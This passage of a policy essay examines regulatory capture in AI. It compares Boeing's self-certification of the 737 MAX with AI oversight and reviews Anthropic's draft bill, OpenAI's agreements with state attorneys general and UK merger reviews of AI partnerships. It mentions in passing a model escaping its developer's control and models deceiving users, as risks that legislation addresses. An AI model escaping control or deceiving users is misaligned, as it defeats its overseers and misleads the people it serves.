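In December 2025 President Trump pursued a similar aim by executive order, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state's laws, so the order did not ban state regulation, although Birhane and colleagues describe it that way. The administration gave the industry much of what it wanted in principle, but not the legal certainty that an act of Congress would have provided.

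### How Boeing helped certify its own aircraft

Companies can also gain influence over inspections. Boeing's own employees did much of the work of certifying the design of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House of Representatives committee published a detailed investigation in September 2020.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it has long delegated some of the work to manufacturers' staff. Under the system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose these employees, and they reported to its managers. A few dozen FAA officials oversaw the work of the roughly 1,500 employees involved.

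Boeing announced the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. Simulator training is expensive for airlines, so Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without it. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required the training.

The MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push it down. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

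Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful and let it act on a reading from a single sensor. In March 2016 FAA officials who did not know about the more powerful version agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The agency certified the aircraft a year later.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the pilots could not regain control. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019.

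Much of this was deception, which is different from capture. Officials who approve a system without knowing what it does have not taken the company's side. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

Other findings do suggest capture. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers, including over how well the MAX's design protected its rudder cables from engine debris. In 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who acted for the FAA, and 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. In October 2018, after lobbying by Boeing and weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law that encouraged still more delegation. That law cannot explain the approval of MCAS, because the MAX was already in service.

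### Where AI oversight resembles aviation

Like Boeing, AI developers know far more about their products than any official does, and they are under pressure to keep pace with competitors. They also run most of the tests on their own models, so an official who depends on those results could easily miss a late change to a model, as the FAA did with MCAS.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would delegate oversight more formally. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI laboratories and their models. A laboratory could pay its evaluators as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results".

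Outside evaluators would improve on Boeing's system, in which the company's own employees acted for the government. But the rule on payment would not stop a laboratory from replacing a strict evaluator with a lenient one, as plants could under Gujarat's old audit system. A stronger law would also take the choice of evaluator away from the laboratory.

Aviation has several protections that AI lacks. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, whereas no American agency has to approve an AI model before its release. Aviation engineers have agreed standards for how often a critical system may fail, but no such standard exists for how often a model may deceive its users. Crash investigators can usually recover a flight recorder and reconstruct what happened. Tracing a cyberattack or a bad medical decision back to a fault in a model may be much harder.

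AI is in some ways easier for outsiders to scrutinise than aircraft. Outside researchers can start testing a model the day it goes on sale, whereas few people outside Boeing knew that MCAS existed. Foreign authorities can help in both industries. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about the most capable models and evaluate them itself. A developer that had captured its American regulators would still have to satisfy foreign ones to sell abroad.

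### Two opposite accusations

Some critics think AI companies want safety rules that would keep out smaller rivals. This resembles Stigler's theory that an industry values control over entry more than cash. Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to favour companies such as Google and Facebook, because they gain a lot from influencing the rules while everyone else loses only a little. He would rely mainly on existing fraud, contract and injury law.

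This could happen without any bad intent. If a safety law cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $44 billion would lose about 0.02 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would lose 20 per cent.

Other critics think the companies use talk of innovation and national security to avoid rules altogether. Abiri calls the bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight to stay ahead of its rivals. He argues that the lead doesn't last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty.

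If Abiri is right, the case for deregulation is bad, but that doesn't prove that companies made officials believe it. American politicians had their own reasons to worry about China. The two accusations can both be true, even of one company. A developer might want federal rules that its small competitors cannot afford to comply with and also want Congress to override stricter state laws.

### The dispute over Anthropic's proposals

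Anthropic's draft bill drew both accusations within days of *Politico* publishing it on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

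Many AI safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was far too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, and that the company seemed to have put its business interests ahead of safety.

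David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who used to be his AI czar, objected that the draft would cover too many companies. It treated a model as advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A rough calculation shows how low that limit is. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or about 7 million hours. At $2 an hour for each chip, the training would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. Sacks put today's leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). At the same prices, training one of those would cost $1.4 billion.

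Sacks had a good point about the limit, but the limit is poor evidence of Anthropic's motive because the EU's AI Act has used the same figure since 2024. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". Raising the limit would be a useful test of motive, because a company that wanted to burden small rivals would resist the change, while one concerned about the most capable models could easily accept it.

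Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it worrying that Anthropic would offer such a text even as a starting point. The company promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

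On 30 November Amodei published a more demanding plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In it he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside audits, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. He also wanted limits on how quickly AI could help build its successors, and slower development at the frontier. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that a new model could not help develop the next one for 60 to 90 days, and that the government might be able to block training or releases. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

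The plan's audits would burden small companies most, if the law covered them, because audits are largely a fixed cost. The waiting period could hurt the leader, because a competitor 90 days behind could catch up if it did not have to wait as well. If every developer had to wait after reaching the same level of capability, their order would stay much the same, so Anthropic would keep its position and the public would gain time for testing.

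A proposal to let the government block releases is harder to explain as self-interest. The Trump administration had already tried to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's demands, and a future government could use the new power against the company too. Anthropic has also begun voluntarily admitting embedded evaluators, a modest burden that its competitors did not have to take on. But evaluators who work beside a developer's engineers every day could come to share their outlook, so embedding them carries its own risk of cultural capture.

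Sacks has an interest in the outcome too. He co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups, and he would rather leave AI to product liability law than to an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Wei and colleagues caution that companies sometimes accuse others of regulatory capture when doing so serves their own interests. No regulator has adopted Amodei's plan, so it could be at most an attempt at capture.

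### What companies asked for and what governments enacted

Comparing requests with results is a better test of both accusations than judging motives.

| Measure | What companies wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024), which required safety plans and exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic thought the amended version probably did more good than harm | The governor vetoed it |
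| EU AI Act (2024) | Several companies sought looser rules for general-purpose models | Became law, with lighter duties for some open models |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Several large companies supported it; Anthropic opposed it | The Senate removed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025), which requires published safety policies and incident reports | Anthropic endorsed it; some industry groups opposed it | Became law |
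| Federal limits on advanced AI (2026) | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for them | Congress had passed none by early December |

The results give little support to the idea that companies have used safety rules to exclude rivals. SB 53 applies to models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it spares the start-ups that such a scheme would target. The law resembles what Anthropic already did voluntarily, and one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues had suggested that large companies might want the law to codify their existing practices. Even so, the public may be better off with those practices in law, since a company can no longer drop them when a partner or competitor gives it a reason to.

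More evidence supports the idea that companies have avoided rules. California's governor vetoed the stricter bill after the industry campaigned against it, then signed a milder one a year later. This fits what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. But prominent academics and members of Congress also opposed the stricter bill, and the governor objected that it singled out models by their size rather than by how people used them. The companies may have changed the result, but we cannot tell from the public record whether he would have signed the bill without their campaign.

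The lack of federal rules is even harder to interpret. If the leading developers had captured the federal government, it would presumably have done what they asked, but ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on their warnings. A month later, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described the industry's leaders as a growing political liability. Other companies and investors who want fewer rules may have had more influence, or officials may distrust regulation.

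The developers may also be asking for more regulation in public than they seek in private. Wei and colleagues noted that many companies that publicly supported AI regulation were much less supportive in private. The gap between Anthropic's confidential draft in October and Amodei's essay in November fits that pattern, although he may have toughened the proposals in response to criticism.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want to pass AI legislation. Until now, AI executives could ask for strict rules knowing that Congress was unlikely to pass them. If a serious bill advances, the amendments their lobbyists propose will be better evidence of what the companies want than the executives' essays, especially amendments on who chooses the evaluators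 and which state laws the bill would override.

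## Which safeguards against capture have worked?

Congress has passed no limits on advanced AI, so developers have to rely on their own charters, agreements with state officials, merger reviews and the terms of their commercial contracts to protect against capture. The clearest proof that one of these safeguards works would be a case where it stopped a partner from getting something the developer's purpose ruled out. Hardly any safeguard has faced that test in public, although some have changed a deal or revealed a hidden contract.

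### Do unusual company structures change what developers do?

In a comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published through the AI Now Institute on 19 November 2026, Lévesque concludes that all three settle conflicts between mission and money "in favor of financial interest". The companies have different legal forms, and OpenAI has changed its form twice. If legal form had much effect, the three should act differently under pressure, and OpenAI's conduct should have changed along with its form.

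Lévesque's explanation is the cost of AI. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, including $13 billion that month, and a company that must keep returning to investors cannot often disappoint them. In *Coming Soon* (2026), her announcement of the study, she wrote that structures meant to balance commercial and wider aims "cannot withstand financial pressure".

Yet each of the three companies accepted a commercial cost at least once in 2026. Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an ethics review, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic took the greatest risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms. These cases refute the claim that commercial interests always prevail over a company's mission. They don't show that the mission usually prevails, since Google signed a classified contract two months after leaving the contest, OpenAI was selling a replacement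 model within weeks, and Anthropic's refusal made Claude more popular.

Lévesque's narrower claim, that structure alone does not force a company to keep its promises, fits the evidence better. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave power over the board to people charged with protecting the mission, yet OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon while Anthropic refused one. No public account attributes the refusal to Anthropic's trust. Dario Amodei told TIME that watching OpenAI's 2023 crisis had made him feel Anthropic's structure "was the right approach", but the trust has never publicly fought executives or investors. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, instead concluded from the crisis that society must not let private companies alone control how AI spreads.

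Lévesque expects stock-market listings to weaken the mission further but also to give outsiders new tools, including securities law. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety practices, and the market regulator can penalise it. That should discourage a developer from secretly shortening its safety tests to please a partner, but it would do little to stop one that announced the change first.

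### Who can enforce a public benefit?

Only shareholders with enough stock can enforce a Delaware company's public benefit duties, and they sue on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. Someone harmed by an unsafe model might bring an ordinary injury claim, but could not sue to enforce those duties.

A shareholder who gets to court then faces a standard that is lenient towards directors. Delaware law protects their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved it. Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a conflict. *AI Governance*, a guide by the investment firm Variant, concludes that for directors "Going through the motions is enough".

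Suppose the directors of a listed developer cut outside testing from six weeks to three after a cloud provider complained. The minutes show that they discussed the public benefit at length and sincerely believed earlier access would help users. A shareholder who sued would probably lose. The shareholder's case would be stronger if the director who proposed the change also worked for the provider.

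Vague charters add to the difficulty. Vital Farms, an egg producer, names six public benefits, including "bringing joy to our customers", and the software company Veeva promises to make the industries it serves "more productive". Anthropic's "long-term benefit of humanity" is a more serious aim, but a judge would find it no easier to apply. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have set a precedent on whether a mission binds an AI company, but it failed because he sued too late. When Musk filed the suit, the legal scholar Tallarita (2024) warned that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake.

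### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

State attorneys general can enforce a charity's promises. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets there. Both can sue OpenAI without owning shares in it.

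Both attorneys general examined OpenAI's plan to restructure. The company first proposed ending the nonprofit's control over the business, which would have suited investors who wanted a conventional company. It dropped that part of the plan in 2025 after the attorneys general intervened. Delaware's announcement gives its own attorney general much of the credit, but OpenAI also cited discussions with both offices when it changed course. Former employees, campaigners and Musk also objected, so the pressure did not come only from the officials. Even so, this is the best example so far of a safeguard changing an AI developer's decision. Investors got their ordinary shares, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the board.

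The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) contains most of the detail.

| Condition | What it can block | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | An investor using its shares to choose the board | The foundation may give up this power |
| The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that elect directors | A takeover or a quiet change to the charter | The foundation's board may agree |
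| On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission | Trading safety for shareholders' returns | Other commercial decisions fall outside the rule |
| The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds | A launch date chosen to suit a partner | The committee has to be willing to act |
| The committee's chair and one other foundation director must stay off the company's board | A complete overlap between the two boards | All the other directors may sit on both |

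The rule on safety is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation. A director who shortened a safety test to protect revenue from Microsoft would break the rule, even after carefully weighing safety against revenue. But the rule probably would not have stopped OpenAI from extending Microsoft's licence to 2032, unless someone could show that the extension was a safety or security question.

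California also obtained ways to monitor OpenAI. The company must publish an annual report on its mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter. The foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of its own power over the board. This gives the state time to object but no automatic veto. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute.

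The state had an economic interest in the outcome. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, and the agreement emphasizes the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. Nothing suggests that the attorney general softened the conditions in return, but a state that wants a company to stay may hesitate to take it to court.

Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Weissman overlooks the dismissal of Altman in 2023, although Altman's reinstatement supports his doubts. The new conditions would not prevent a repeat of that crisis, since no agreement with a state can stop employees from accepting jobs at Microsoft. No one has reported that the safety committee ordered OpenAI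 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It considered the result a substantial improvement but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The concessions may not last. According to Fortune (2026), a Harvard scholar predicted that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made a stock-market listing difficult. The attorneys general's response would test the safeguard, because by then investors would have an interest in removing it.

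### Foundations that own companies in Denmark

Denmark has much longer experience with foundations that control large businesses. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about three-quarters of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but just over a quarter of the shares. Foundations also control the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. Such a foundation has no owners who could sell it, and a public authority supervises it and must approve changes to its charter.

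Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues found that Danish companies owned by foundations had more stable ownership, borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. This is good evidence that a foundation can protect a business from takeovers and impatient investors for decades, but weaker evidence that it can protect a public purpose. A typical Danish foundation exists partly to keep its company healthy and gives some of the profits to research or charity, so what is good for the company usually serves the foundation's purpose. A foundation that owns an AI developer has a harder job, because it may have to stop the company from selling a profitable model.

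Thomsen and the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann also compared foundation-owned companies. They found that companies performed better financially when the foundation kept more distance from them, for example by having fewer directors in common. The cause may run the other way, because foundations may find it easier to leave successful companies alone. Still, the finding gives some reason to worry about OpenAI's agreement, which requires only two of the foundation's directors to stay off the company's board.

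A foundation's votes can be decisive when it uses them. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chair and six other directors would leave after a disagreement with the foundation, whose own chair then took over the company's board. The foundation wanted faster change at a business that was losing ground to a competitor, so it was defending the company's commercial prospects. OpenAI's nonprofit board had comparable legal power in 2023 but could not make its decision last. Unlike OpenAI, Novo Nordisk paid for its research out of profits and had no partner ready to hire its whole staff.

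Fried and Reiter are more pessimistic about guardians who can overrule investors. Their abstract, carried by LexBlog, says that companies had used such self-appointed guardians only once before, at Ben & Jerry's, and that the experiment failed. Their count omits the Danish foundations, perhaps reasonably, because a Danish foundation usually owns a large part of its company and loses money when profits fall. The members of Ben & Jerry's independent board had no such stake. Like a Danish foundation, the OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI's business. This stake should make investors trust it more, but it also gives the foundation a financial reason to favour growth.

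### Britain's test of "material influence"

Merger law can apply to a partner that has no majority stake or board seat. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recognises three levels of control. A company has material influence if it can affect another's policy, de facto control if it can determine that policy, and a controlling interest if it has outright voting control. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), owning 25 per cent of the shares usually gives material influence, and a smaller stake may do so if it comes with, for example, a board seat. The CMA also considers whether a developer depends on a partner for money, computing or distribution.

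Under the rules that applied in 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could review a partnership only if it found that the partner had influence over the developer and the deal met one of two further conditions. Either the developer had British revenue above £70 million, or the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product in Britain. The CMA generally has only four months to act once a deal is complete and its terms are known. These limits affected its decisions on AI partnerships.

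| Partnership | Finding on influence | Why the CMA took no further action |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Undecided | Anthropic's British revenue and the companies' joint market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | No material influence | There was no change of control to review |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | A high degree of material influence, but not control | The influence dated from 2019, too long ago to review |

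The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is especially valuable because officials read the two companies' internal documents. Microsoft had few formal rights, and it never used the right it held until 2023 to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board. But it did use its money and its control of compute to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, though redactions make it unclear whether Microsoft objected. OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems to have accepted it.

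OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft could not materially influence it. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. By then OpenAI was preparing to restructure and wanted to loosen Microsoft's hold, so it had a reason to emphasise the pressure. But Microsoft admitted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019.

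The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the crisis of November 2023. Microsoft gave its views on the new board through Altman, but the CMA judged that its role was not decisive. This makes it less likely that Microsoft's objection kept Diane Greene off the board.

We can't tell from any of this whether Microsoft's influence harmed OpenAI's mission, because the CMA intervenes to protect competition. It uses a company's "policy" to mean the company's behaviour in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims. If a cloud provider persuaded a developer to release a model after three weeks of testing instead of six, customers would have another product to choose from sooner, and competition might even increase.

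The inquiry may still have reduced Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Important terms of the partnership changed during its 15 months, as the law firm Macfarlanes points out. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat and its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity, and the CMA relied on the end of that exclusivity in deciding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. But OpenAI also needed more compute, which is enough to explain why the exclusivity ended, and the published decision does not say that regulators asked for the change. The campaign group Foxglove thought the outcome showed that the government's push for growth had "defanged" the CMA, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*.

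In January 2026 the government proposed narrowing the CMA's powers by replacing the open-ended test of material influence with a fixed list of criteria. If the list left out the supply of compute, the CMA could lose the ability to examine one of Microsoft's main sources of influence over OpenAI. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) notes that committees of the CMA's board would also replace the independent panels that decide merger cases, which raises concerns about independence. Ministers promised to legislate as soon as Parliament had time, according to A&O Shearman.

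### Several suppliers and shares without votes

Comparing two CMA decisions suggests that having a second supplier protects a developer better than denying an investor votes. Neither Microsoft nor Google had a director on the board of the developer it invested in. Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, and Microsoft's votes covered little beyond the usual investor protections. Yet the CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI, while Google had no material influence over Anthropic.

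The most obvious difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is how much each depended on one supplier. OpenAI had bought all its computing from Microsoft for years. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) observes that Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on a single company. Most of Anthropic's contacts with Google concerned technical matters, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting commercial policy.

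The two cases differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a second supplier. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and held an exclusive licence to most of its technology. The CMA also looked at Anthropic in 2024, before Anthropic made its largest computing commitments. But OpenAI's later history also suggests that having other suppliers limits a partner's control, since Microsoft lost much of its control over where OpenAI's models ran once Amazon and others could supply computing. As in the bargaining model, a severe shortage of chips would make alternative suppliers a weaker safeguard.

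The CMA also examined Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral. Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* reports that the CMA found the agreements were not important enough to make Mistral dependent on Microsoft. A developer can thus accept money and cloud services from a large technology company without giving it material influence, if the deal is small compared with the developer's other options.

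Non-voting shares block one route to capture. Amazon and Google cannot use their stakes to replace Anthropic's directors, however large those stakes become. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* nevertheless suggests that AI companies may have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders, since suppliers and staff may threaten the mission more. Amazon and Google have also obtained the right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. The CMA thought such rights could in principle contribute to influence, but it gave Google's less weight because other investors had similar rights and did not necessarily want the same things.

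### Disclosure of contracts

Google's consultation right was in a side letter that Google and Anthropic first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of the rights in the letter only 18 months later, in April 2024, while investigating Amazon. The public still cannot see all of these rights, because the CMA redacted some of them.

Disclosure does not prevent capture by itself, but the other safeguards depend on it. Without it, shareholders cannot sue over a conflict of interest because they don't know it exists, and a regulator may miss its deadline to act. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) shows another weakness of relying on competition authorities to prevent capture. Amazon had invested $4 billion and obtained consultation rights, but the CMA could close the case without deciding whether those rights amounted to influence because Anthropic's British revenue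 was small.

Anthropic has since disclosed much more about its spending commitments and its investors' shares through its stock-market listing. No study has compared developers that publish their contracts with developers that keep them secret, so nobody knows whether disclosure makes partners more restrained. The most useful terms to publish would be those that affect safety decisions, such as a duty to give a cloud provider advance notice of a launch or to supply it with new models on the same day as everyone else. Companies could publish these terms and still black out prices.

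### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Independent payment has the strongest evidence of any safeguard discussed here, although the evidence comes from factories. In the Gujarat trial, auditors told the truth far more often when plants could no longer choose or pay them and technicians rechecked their readings. A similar system for AI would collect fees from developers in a central fund, assign evaluators at random and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The developer could not then reward a lenient evaluator with more work, and a partner that wanted an early launch would find it harder to get a favourable report by pressuring the developer.

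OpenAI's agreement with California already uses part of this idea. When the foundation gives notice of a change of control, a change to the mission or a similarly major corporate decision, the attorney general may hire experts to review it, and the foundation must pay their reasonable costs. The state chooses the experts, so OpenAI cannot replace one whose conclusions it dislikes. But the arrangement does not pay for anyone to test a model.
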